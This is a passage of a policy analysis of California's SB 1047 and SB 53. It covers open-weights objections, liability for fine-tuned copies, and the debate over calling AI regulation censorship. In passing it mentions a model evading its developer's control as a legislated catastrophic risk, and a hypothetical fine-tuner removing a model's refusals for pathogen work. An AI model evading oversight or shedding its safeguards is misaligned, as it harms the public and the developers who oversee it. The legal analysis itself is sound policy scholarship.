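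EFF was therefore consistent, but its position on AB 412 is only limited evidence of its independence. Large AI companies would also prefer not to search their training data for copyright owners, so EFF's principle and their commercial interest led to the same position. EFF's insistence on a fully public CalCompute is better evidence, because it would have created a competitor to the cloud companies and given them no role in funding it.

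## The open-source objection to SB 1047 and the replies to it

The open-source objection to SB 1047 was that the bill would make releasing the weights of large models illegal or too risky. Unlike the constitutional argument about code, this objection depended on the bill's exact wording, which kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August 2024. Some of the opponents' claims were fair at first but wrong by the time the legislature voted, and one of Senator Wiener's assurances in July was not yet fully supported by the bill's text.

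### The campaign and its claims

Andreessen Horowitz was the most prominent opponent. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece published on 19 June, its partner Anjney Midha (2024) said that legal risk would leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed" and asked Californians to call their Assembly members and urge a no vote. Y Combinator organised a letter from dozens of start-up founders. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI and includes IBM and Meta, published a statement, and the California Chamber of Commerce lobbied on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote separately in August, in a much milder tone.

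Four claims came up repeatedly, and they aged differently.

| Claim | Spring 2024 text | Text from 20 June to early August | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown duty banned open weights | Arguable | Probably false, but badly drafted | False |
| Original developers answered for every modified copy | Partly true: they had to anticipate what fine-tuning could add | Largely true below 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning | Partly true: they owed reasonable care |
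| Developers risked prison for wrong predictions | False: perjury requires a knowing falsehood | False for the same reason | False: no criminal penalties |
| The bill covered start-ups | Possible, as there was no cost condition | Only if they spent over $100 million on training or fine-tuned on a huge scale | Only if they spent over $100 million on training or $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning |

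Lovely's *Lies and deception*, the most hostile account of the campaign, traced how the claims spread. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's kill switch would devastate the open-source community, without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi cited Li, along with a critical letter from several members of Congress, when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. Lovely did not show that Andreessen Horowitz had asked Li to write anything, and she may have believed what she wrote. But a governor who treated Li, Pelosi and OpenAI as three independent opinions would have counted some of the same reasoning more than once.

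### Whether the shutdown duty banned open weights

SB 1047 barred developers from training a covered model until they could carry out a "full shutdown." In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance interpreted a spring version of this requirement as covering the model and all its derivatives. Developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so under that interpretation nobody could lawfully release a covered model's weights. The only exception was for models without hazardous capabilities. The AI Alliance expected few models, if any, to qualify, because developers had to assess a model before training it and count any dangerous capability that outside experts could add later.

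The 5 June text was already narrower. It limited a shutdown to machines in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a computing-cluster operator. It also excluded copies that people had obtained under a licence offered to everyone without individual negotiation, which is how companies usually release open weights. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced it with a simpler definition. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself, and told the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

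The simpler definition listed "a covered model" and, separately, "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so the condition about control applied only to derivatives. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that recent amendments made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August that the duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

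Andreessen Horowitz read that definition correctly but ignored the one for derivatives, which included any "unmodified copy" of a covered model. A copy on a stranger's computer was therefore probably a derivative outside the developer's control, which the developer did not need to be able to shut down. But a cautious lawyer could have worried that a court would treat the copy as a covered model too. Lovely called the kill-switch claim false without mentioning this ambiguity. The California Legislature resolved it in August by changing the first item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

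Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as regulators can. That would be a serious objection to a switch inside the model, but a weaker one to a company's ability to turn off its own servers. The final bill kept the separate shutdown duty for operators of large computing clusters. A company running a downloaded model at a large enough scale could therefore lose its rented machines, even though the model's original developer had no control over them.

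### Whether developers answered for modified copies

Midha compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar comparison with engines, and Mozilla's group made one with word processors. All three argued that the maker of a general tool cannot control what strangers do with it.

They had good reason to worry about the bill's spring and early June texts. On 5 June the bill still required developers not to release a model if someone might use a derivative of it to cause critical harm. A derivative remained the original developer's responsibility until someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

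The committee's June amendments eased the shutdown duty but strengthened this objection. The bill had exempted derivatives from most requirements, and the committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim the copy was exempt. It closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. It also thought "refrain" might only mean trying not to release a dangerous model, so it wrote an outright prohibition.

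The committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. This barely changed the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which had been 2.5 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, it lowered the threshold from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to about an eighth of that. Under both rules, the original developer remained responsible for copies that others had altered with far more training than it takes to change a model's behaviour, as the committee admitted.

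The standard developers had to meet also changed. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, let a developer avoid the main duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By June the legislature had changed this to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. Midha still said that developers had to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. His claim exaggerated even the first version's standard and was plainly wrong about the version under consideration when he made it.

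In August, amendments changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Compliance now depended on the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer that had tested sensibly could comply even if someone else later defeated its safeguards. The same amendments required a model to have "materially" enabled a harm, and the final text excluded harms unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled them.

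In his July letter, Wiener hardly addressed modified copies. He argued that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, and that the bill added little to existing law. Under SB 1047, he wrote, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. That understated the state's powers, because the committee's text also let the state act against an imminent threat to public safety.

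Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit negligence claims for purely economic loss. This is a weak answer for the disasters the bill addressed, because most people killed or injured in an attack would have no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely economic.

### Whether developers risked prison

Y Combinator's letter, as Wiener quoted it, said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha also warned of "jail time". The bill did apply the penalty of perjury, first to certifications that a model lacked hazardous capabilities and later to annual certificates of compliance. But an honest mistake would not have been perjury in any version. Wiener made this point and compared the certificates to driver's licence applications and tax returns, on which people can also commit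 perjury. The same reply applies to EFF's similar complaint in March.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument in its August letter. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law but pointed out that the sworn statements would be vague. An executive would have to describe the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause. Lawyers would recommend listing every imaginable danger to protect the executive, and regulators would learn less from the statements. The firm cited financial-reporting research, which found that more disclosure makes analysts' decisions worse beyond a certain point. This is a good argument for removing criminal penalties for forecasts while still requiring companies to make them.

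The California Chamber of Commerce separately objected to the exemption certificate because developers had to decide before training whether a model was free of hazardous capabilities, but could not test the model until they had trained it. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, so developers would have the full set of duties for every covered model.

The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and turned the annual certificate into an ordinary statement of compliance. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written from the supporters' side, states that the amended bill had no criminal penalties. The bill still prohibited materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only as a civil matter.

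### Whether the bill covered start-ups

The spring text had no cost condition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it also covered models expected to perform as well as those above the threshold. As methods improved, a small company might have matched that performance cheaply and had its model covered by the bill. The $100 million condition, added by 5 June, mostly removed that possibility.

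Midha called the new cost condition no better, and asked whether the cost would include data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. The bill counted only the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, which settled most of these questions. He also expected falling computing costs to bring more models under the bill. The 10²⁶ threshold alone would have had that effect, but a model also had to cost $100 million to train, and cheaper computing would bring models below that amount.

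Wiener therefore insisted that start-ups were not covered. Andreessen Horowitz gave four reasons for disagreeing:

- Many AI start-ups, including some in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million. This is true, but the bill counted the cost of computing for one model, not a company's total funding. A company that could spend so much on a single training run would be a start-up only in a generous sense of the word.
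- The fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. This was correct, and Wiener's own letter said that massive fine-tuning could bring a developer under the bill. The August text added a minimum of $10 million.
- Anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong. Derivatives had no minimum amount of fine-tuning, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who fine-tuned a model below the threshold was not one.
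- At least three existing models had already passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm named GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, but their makers had used that much computing power for the original training. The threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

Critics had a better argument about indirect effects, which the $100 million condition did not prevent. Small companies often build on open models that larger ones release, as the AI Alliance pointed out. If Meta decided that releasing its next model was too risky, a start-up that planned to use it would suffer, even though the bill placed no duties on the start-up.

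### What the two letters left out

Wiener asked both investors for detailed proposals to improve the bill, and said that neither had sent any. Andreessen Horowitz's reply identified real drafting faults but proposed no replacement language. Midha said in his interview that he wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI. No edit to SB 1047 could have achieved that, which may be why the firm proposed none. The California Chamber of Commerce eventually took a similar position, saying that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill.

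Some of Andreessen Horowitz's other objections preceded changes to the bill and may have prompted them. The firm warned that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public-records requests. The final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from those requests and let developers redact trade secrets from the published versions. In its letter, the firm also questioned Wiener's claim that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The bill's definition of a developer never mentioned California, so Wiener was relying on an assumption about its reach. But the firm drew conflicting conclusions from the same omission, arguing both that the bill unlawfully burdened other states' commerce and that developers could escape it by moving out of California.

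The two sides also disagreed about the bill's advisory committee for open-source AI. Wiener presented it as support for open development. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the committee's guidelines could only add to duties that already applied to everyone, and that a court might use them as evidence of what was reasonable. The bill's wording better supports Andreessen Horowitz's reading, because the committee could advise the legislature on tax credits but could not relax any duty for an open model.

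The letter's constitutional arguments concerned interstate commerce and vagueness, not free speech. It cited *Reno v. ACLU* only in a footnote about the chilling effect of unclear laws. There is also little sign that the firm adopted its support for open source just to oppose the bill. It had defended open models in a filing to a federal agency in March 2024, and this stated principle matched its commercial interest, since it invests in open-source developers.

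### Mozilla's letter and the new regulator

On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they were "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and supported his aims. They praised CalCompute, thanked his staff for listening, and did not mention prison or accuse anyone of bad faith. But their disagreement was larger than their tone suggested, because they thought the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure".

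Their main concern was that developers would have to identify tests that could give reasonable assurance about every derivative. Like Andreessen Horowitz, they thought nobody could honestly certify this, but they added a reason the firm had not given, which was that a developer could control how people used an open model only by intruding on their privacy. They also asked Wiener to broaden the definition of open-source AI, because many developers release weights with legal restrictions on use.

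The third request concerned the Frontier Model Division, the state body that would have overseen the bill. From 2027 the division could have changed the computing thresholds, and the three organisations feared that it would not raise them as larger models proved harmless. Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill put no limits on the division's choices. But the bill required the division to follow the scientific literature and consider comments from the open-source community, and did not let it change the $100 million condition.

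The August amendments removed the division from the bill. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have set the thresholds and auditing rules, and its regulations would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for a member of the open-source community. The bill required the agency to update the thresholds every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic reading of the August text, predicted that the fixed dollar amounts would soon matter more than the thresholds because computing was getting cheaper. The agency could then have exempted more models but could not have extended the bill to cheaper ones.

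Mozilla still objected when the bill reached Newsom. It acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but said the board overseeing the thresholds would not have to update them as AI proved safe. That claim was too strong, because the bill required yearly updates. The risk of outdated thresholds was real but limited, since an overcautious agency could have kept harmless models covered only if they cost more than $100 million to train.

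Anthropic probably had more influence on these changes than the open-source groups did. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic prompted many of the amendments made in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, after it wrote a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and does not release their weights, had its own reasons to want a reasonable-care standard and no new regulator, but open-source developers also benefited from both.

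Some of the changes made the bill stricter. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the ban on releasing dangerous models applied to commercial or public use and did not mention private use. The final text covered a developer's own use of a model for anything besides training, testing or legal compliance. It also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

### The exception for public information

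Early versions of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee worried that this test was too generous to developers. If a robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer could argue that a person could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exception to harms caused by information that was otherwise publicly accessible.

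The committee was not satisfied with the new wording either. It wrote that advanced AI would be "effectively inheriting" some of the protections that websites have under Section 230. A website is not usually liable for a dangerous recipe that a user uploads, and under the exception a developer would not be liable for a model that repeated the recipe. The comparison is loose, because Section 230 depends on who created the material, while the exception depended on whether people could find it elsewhere. The committee also considered the exception circular, because if one AI system produced dangerous information and someone posted it online, the exception would then cover a second system that repeated it.

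The final text dealt with the circularity by requiring that the information be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. This exception helps open-weights developers, who cannot filter a downloaded model's output, but it covers only information, not a cyberattack that the model carries out itself. A commenter on Mowshowitz's guide argued that because an ordinary person cannot write a good computer virus, a model that can do so might fall outside the exception even if thousands of programmers have the same skill.

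### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million and publishes the weights. Two strangers download the weights.

The first stranger spends $50,000 training the model on data about pathogens and removing its refusals. This training uses far fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the stranger is not a developer and has no duties under SB 1047, although ordinary criminal and civil law still apply. The original company does not have to shut the copy down. If the copy helps someone cause mass casualties, the Attorney General would ask whether the company took reasonable care before release. The company would have a good defence if it had hired experts to try similar fine-tuning and found that the model added little to public information. But if it had tested only the unmodified model, it could face damages and a penalty of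 up to $15 million, a tenth of the training cost.

The drafting was careless here. In August the legislature added the $10 million figure to the definitions of both a derivative and a new covered model. Under the literal text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $50,000 copy was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and the section-by-section summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Even under the literal text, the company would have had to test for later modifications, and its original model might have materially enabled the harm.

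The second stranger is a well-funded company that uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of $30 million. Its version is a new covered model, and the company becomes that model's developer. It must write a safety protocol, test the model, hire an auditor and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable. Most of the responsibility moves to this company, but the original developer still had to consider in its own protocol whether others could use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

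If the same work cost only $8 million because computing had become cheaper, the second company would no longer be a developer either. Mowshowitz estimated that 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. After that, a fine-tuner could have passed the operations threshold without taking over responsibility, and the original developer would probably have had more altered copies to worry about.

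### The objection that survived

The AI Alliance asked for three changes: a workable exemption, duties limited to models under the developer's control, and specific exceptions for open source. The committee removed the exemption instead of fixing it. The legislature limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but did not limit the duty to prevent harm in the same way. It did not add the open-source exceptions.

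A developer therefore still had to consider what others could do to a model after release. In late August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* argued that this would prevent the open release of large models, because a third party could add weapons data that the original developer had deliberately left out. The coalition was wrong to call developers "automatically liable", since the bill now required only reasonable care. But it also raised the harder question of whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out such modifications.

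Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits and does not demand certainty. He thought that a developer that cannot take reasonable care to prevent a mass-casualty attack has a flawed plan for releasing its model and should stop until it has fixed the problem. He also considered the limit on shutdowns a special favour to open models, and possibly a dangerous one, because nobody could recall a released model that turned out to be harmful.

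That is a strong defence of the rule, but the objection is still partly right. If cheap fine-tuning could turn a model into a serious weapons adviser, the bill would probably have prohibited publishing its weights while allowing a company to sell guarded access to it. Supporters considered this the bill's purpose, while opponents considered it a ban on the most capable open models. They disagreed mainly about how soon such models would exist, how much they would add to what people could already find, and whether developers would learn to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In mid-2024 nobody could settle these questions by testing a publicly released model that had reached the 10²⁶ threshold, because there were none, as Wiener noted in July.

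Two lesser-known provisions made open developers' position worse. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its safety protocol with those of companies that made comparably powerful models. Some of those companies would host their models and monitor every user, which an open developer cannot do. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability to people in exchange for access to a model, so an open developer could not use its licence to make fine-tuners take on that liability.

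## How AI regulation came to be called censorship

In its August 2024 letter against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz objected on grounds of vagueness and interstate commerce, not censorship. On 5 November, five weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) released a podcast episode titled *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*. Within a year, members of Congress, the Commerce Department and a conservative media group were also using the word "censorship" when discussing AI policy.

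They used it for three different claims:

- **Output control:** government will dictate what AI models may say.
- **Forced bias:** anti-discrimination rules make models give false or political answers.
- **Safety as censorship:** a duty to test, secure or report on a model is itself censorship.

### Which laws fit which claim

The claim that AI regulation controls output is a fair description of some state laws. In September 2024 California restricted "deceptive" altered content about political candidates, partly in response to an AI-altered video that parodied Kamala Harris's campaign. A judge blocked the law two weeks after it took effect. In *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), FIRE used this case to warn against laws on AI misinformation but did not mention SB 1047. The claim applies to that bill only in a limited way, because the bill could have kept a model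 off the market for giving useful weapons instructions but had no rule about a model's politics.

The forced-bias claim is mostly about Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, accused states of pursuing a "censorship agenda" in its coverage of President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The group objected that Colorado prohibited unequal effects on protected groups while allowing unequal treatment meant to increase diversity. In the order, Trump warned that the law might force models to produce false results.

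A rule against unequal results could make a model less accurate. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that applicants from one group will default more often, because their incomes are lower on average. The rule might push the bank to change those predictions. EFF answered the general argument by saying that models often discriminate because their training data is skewed, so reducing bias makes them more accurate. It reported that 80 percent of the prison inmates drawn by the image generator Stable Diffusion had darker skin, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gave an example in which correcting for bias caused the error. It described a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Both examples are reasonable, and they show that whether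 such a rule makes a model less accurate depends on how it is applied. The argument does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not regulate bias in a model's answers.

Only the claim that safety duties are censorship would count against frontier AI bills as a class.

### Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings

Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, gave the framing its best-known story in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings that spring in which Biden officials had explained their plans for AI. According to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said the government intended to completely control a small number of large companies, and that officials had told him not to bother with start-ups. Elsewhere, as quoted by Mind Matters, he recalled asking how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was "just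 math and code on the internet". He said the meetings were a reason he endorsed Trump.

If this is accurate, the officials were planning something far more drastic than SB 1047, but their plan would have decided which companies could exist rather than what a chatbot could say. The complaint is therefore mainly about competition. It also bears on speech, because a government that controls the only two or three AI companies could easily pressure them about their models' answers.

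Andreessen's story is hard to check. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* records that he and his partner Ben Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but that does not establish who made the threats. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that Andreessen had described young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024), a post on a sympathetic conservative blog, found it unclear from the Rogan interview whether an official had presented such a plan at a meeting Andreessen attended. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed Andreessen's account.

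Published policy was also much milder. In July 2024, after the meetings, the federal agency that had studied open models advised against restricting their release for the time being. This does not disprove Andreessen's account, since officials may say things in private that they would not publish, but it makes the account a poor guide to what the administration tried to do. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* nevertheless presented his account as exposing a "despotic plan".

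In December Andreessen made a different accusation. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI companies had built in censorship from the start, and he blamed the employees who write their policies (UnHerd, 2024). His example was Google's image generator, which had produced a black George Washington. He thought political control of AI might be a million times more dangerous than political control of social media, because AI would eventually run schools, health care and government. Weiss's publication, The Free Press, disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that he and his wife had been small early investors in it.

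This second accusation is hard to reconcile with the civil-liberties position. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies such as Google. FIRE had argued that AI output deserves constitutional protection. On that view, a company's choices about its model's answers are closer to protected speech than to censorship, and a law correcting those choices would be the constitutional problem.

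### From government grants to safety testing

The House Judiciary Committee came to AI through its existing inquiry into online censorship. In February 2024, its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government accused the National Science Foundation of funding AI tools to censor online speech at scale. Congresswoman Hageman said in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that the grants went to universities and non-profits. In December, a follow-up report by the committee's staff, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accused the federal government of trying to control AI itself. Both reports mainly made the output-control claim, and both accused federal agencies, whereas SB 1047 involved no federal grants or officials.

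The Senate Commerce Committee said that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had begun with bipartisan support to protect national security but had become a censor of social media. It advised members of Congress to remember that before creating an agency for AI.

Critics then extended the word "censorship" from content to safety policy. In March 2025 MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) put Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on a list of 57 censorship initiatives. The description fits the order's provisions on discrimination and the labelling of AI-made content better than its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

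Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in June 2025, when he renamed the federal AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The institute had tested models by agreement with their developers and could not order changes to them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that its successor would still examine cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. Lutnick kept the kind of testing most relevant to frontier bills, which suggests that he did not consider it censorship.

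None of the statements in this table names a frontier safety bill alongside the accusation.

| Date | Speaker | Words used | Aimed at | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Andreessen | "full government control" | Plans he attributed to Biden officials | Control of the market, with output control implied | Grabien |
| December 2024 | Andreessen | "born as censorship machines" | AI companies' own staff | Political bias, but without a law | UnHerd |
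| December 2024 | House Judiciary staff | "Censorship's Next Frontier" | Federal agencies | Output control | Hageman |
| March 2025 | MRC Free Speech America | "Censorship Initiatives" | Biden's 2023 order | Safety as censorship, partly | MRC Free Speech America |
| June 2025 | Lutnick | "censorship and regulations" | The AI Safety Institute's work | Safety as censorship | U.S. Department of Commerce |
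| July 2025 | Trump | "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Models that federal agencies buy | Forced bias | Federal Register |
| December 2025 | MRC Free Speech America | "censorship agenda" | Colorado's discrimination law | Forced bias | MRC Free Speech America |

Trade associations were more careful with the word "censorship." NetChoice called the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, an instrument of censorship. It made a narrower objection to New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the state would be compelling speech. Lawyers have good reason to prefer the narrower claim if they might have to defend it in court.

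The closest civil-liberties source for the broader claim is FIRE's December 2024 article addressed to congressional Republicans and David Sacks, Trump's newly chosen AI adviser. FIRE argued that the law should treat tools for producing knowledge as inseparable from the knowledge itself, and that government can no more regulate a printing press than the words it prints. Read literally, this would also rule out safety duties, although a city may inspect a printing works for fire hazards without censoring the newspaper. FIRE's examples concerned political deepfakes, misinformation and indecency, and it said only that most uses of AI needed no new law, because laws on fraud and defamation already applied.

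Like FIRE, Lutnick treated regulation of the tool as regulation of speech, though there is no sign that he took the argument from FIRE. His statement lacked the limits that FIRE's examples had supplied. Andreessen also went beyond FIRE's position, which concerned government, by complaining about company staff.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks used the clip of Andreessen's interview with Weiss in March 2026 to attack Anthropic, which he said had hired the Biden officials responsible. Anthropic was by then resisting some of the Trump administration's uses of its models, and the accusation about government control of AI companies was useful to the administration in that dispute.

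### Testing the claim on SB 53

SB 53 does not specify what a developer's model may output. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The expected harm must also reach the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage. The definition does not include misinformation, hate speech or political bias, so a chatbot would not create a catastrophic risk merely by insulting the governor or denying climate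 change.

Two of the law's provisions come close to regulating speech. One prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It restricts what a company may say about its own product, as consumer-protection law often does, but does not restrict the product's answers.

The weapons provision comes closer to controlling outputs. If a developer's framework promised that its model would refuse detailed requests about growing a pathogen, and the company secretly removed the refusals, the state could fine it for breaking its own framework, so the law would help keep certain answers from users. But the provision excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, and the developer chose the safeguard. A definition of censorship that covered this would also cover almost any enforceable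 promise about a product that produces text.

The compelled-speech objection fits SB 53 better than the charge of censorship does. A court could decide that California may not make a company publish its opinion of catastrophic risk. Even then, SB 53 would not be a censorship law in the ordinary sense, because its main effect is to give the public more information.

### Pressure without a ban

A more serious argument for using the word "censorship" is that officials can suppress an answer without banning it, by threatening the company that provides it. A vague duty makes such threats more effective, because the company cannot be sure it has complied and may change a lawful answer to avoid an investigation.

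In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case unrelated to AI, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the gun-rights group had plausibly alleged that a New York financial regulator pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. The Court let the claim proceed, although the regulator's powers concerned insurance, not speech. The ACLU represented the association despite disagreeing with it about guns, so people outside the technology industry also worry about informal government pressure on speech.

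The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 included a catch-all for comparable threats, which EFF criticised. For example, a state attorney general who disliked a chatbot's answers about immigration could have used the catch-all to hint that the model was hazardous, then waited for the company to respond.

SB 53 would give him far fewer grounds to act. He would have to connect the answers to a closed list of risks or find some unrelated failure to follow the company's framework. The second route is more realistic, because frameworks are long and companies make mistakes. An investigation is expensive even if it ends without a fine, so a company might well soften the answers on immigration to end it.

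The risk is real but depends heavily on how a bill is drafted. Closed definitions, modest penalties and quick access to a court all reduce it. The argument supports writing safety duties precisely, and would support opposing a bill that let an official define its important terms. It does not show that every safety duty is censorship, just as the New York case did not show that insurance regulation is censorship.

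### The order on "woke AI"

Officials can also use the censorship framing to justify the kind of control it is meant to oppose. Once people accept that a biased model is a form of censorship, an official who decides which answers are unbiased can claim to be defending free speech.

Trump's order of 23 July 2025 comes close to this. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The one ideology the order names as an example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Sacks said that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). If a vendor breaks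 the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The order applies only to government purchases, and it states that government should be hesitant to regulate what private models do. Vendors may also satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example by showing the agency a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This makes the order partly a transparency rule, but it still deals much more with the content of model output than SB 53 does.

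Civil-liberties groups objected quickly. EFF called the order "heavy-handed censorship" and a "blatant attempt to censor the development of LLMs". Cody Venzke of the ACLU was more cautious, telling Government Executive (2025) that the administration's AI plan could end up "potentially censoring" how models discuss race, gender, climate or inequality. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* described the president as having moved from condemning online censorship to demanding it.

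EFF's legal argument was narrower than its language suggested. EFF conceded that the First Amendment allows the government to limit its purchases to services that reflect its own views. But it argued that the government would violate the amendment by using that buying power to change what the public can get. A developer that wants federal contracts may adjust its main model to suit the government, and everyone else then receives the adjusted version.

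How likely that is depends partly on engineering costs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology official, told Government Executive that companies might instead keep two versions of a model, one for agencies and one for the public. Separate versions would greatly weaken EFF's argument. But a developer that found a single model cheaper to maintain would have a reason to give the public the government's version.

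R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* called a First Amendment conflict unlikely, because the order does not directly regulate how anyone makes or uses a model. But it criticized the order's undefined terms and quoted FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, who said that things get "hairy" when government decides what such principles mean in practice. This argument about vague duties is stronger against the order than against SB 53, because the order makes a model's neutrality on race and gender a condition of the contract. An official who wanted different answers on those subjects would not need to find a pretext in a safety framework.

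## Company money in advocacy groups

Shared funding is the easiest to check of the three explanations for why advocacy groups and companies raise the same objections, because gifts appear in accounts and tax filings. EFF's accounts offer little support for this explanation. In the financial year in which EFF wrote its letter on SB 1047, companies supplied 2.7 percent of its income, and their employees or customers had directed almost three-quarters of that money. But a small total does not rule out influence. Economists who studied thousands of other non-profits found that soon after a company's foundation gave a group money, the group was more likely to join a regulatory debate and sounded slightly more like the donor.

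### Who controls each kind of income

A payment gives influence mainly to someone who can decide not to repeat it.

Membership dues give each member very little influence when many people pay small amounts. EFF's *Corporate Giving and Sponsorships* (2026), an appeal to businesses, reports 32,000 annual members, and no single member could damage EFF by leaving. But a trade association's members are companies, and one departure may cost it a noticeable share of its budget.

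A corporate donation gives a company leverage because the company can reconsider it every year. The leverage is weaker when other people choose the recipient, as when the company matches an employee's gift. Founders and executives can also give in their own names or through foundations, and an advocacy group's accounts do not list that money as corporate income. EFF's 2024 report, for example, thanks Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder.

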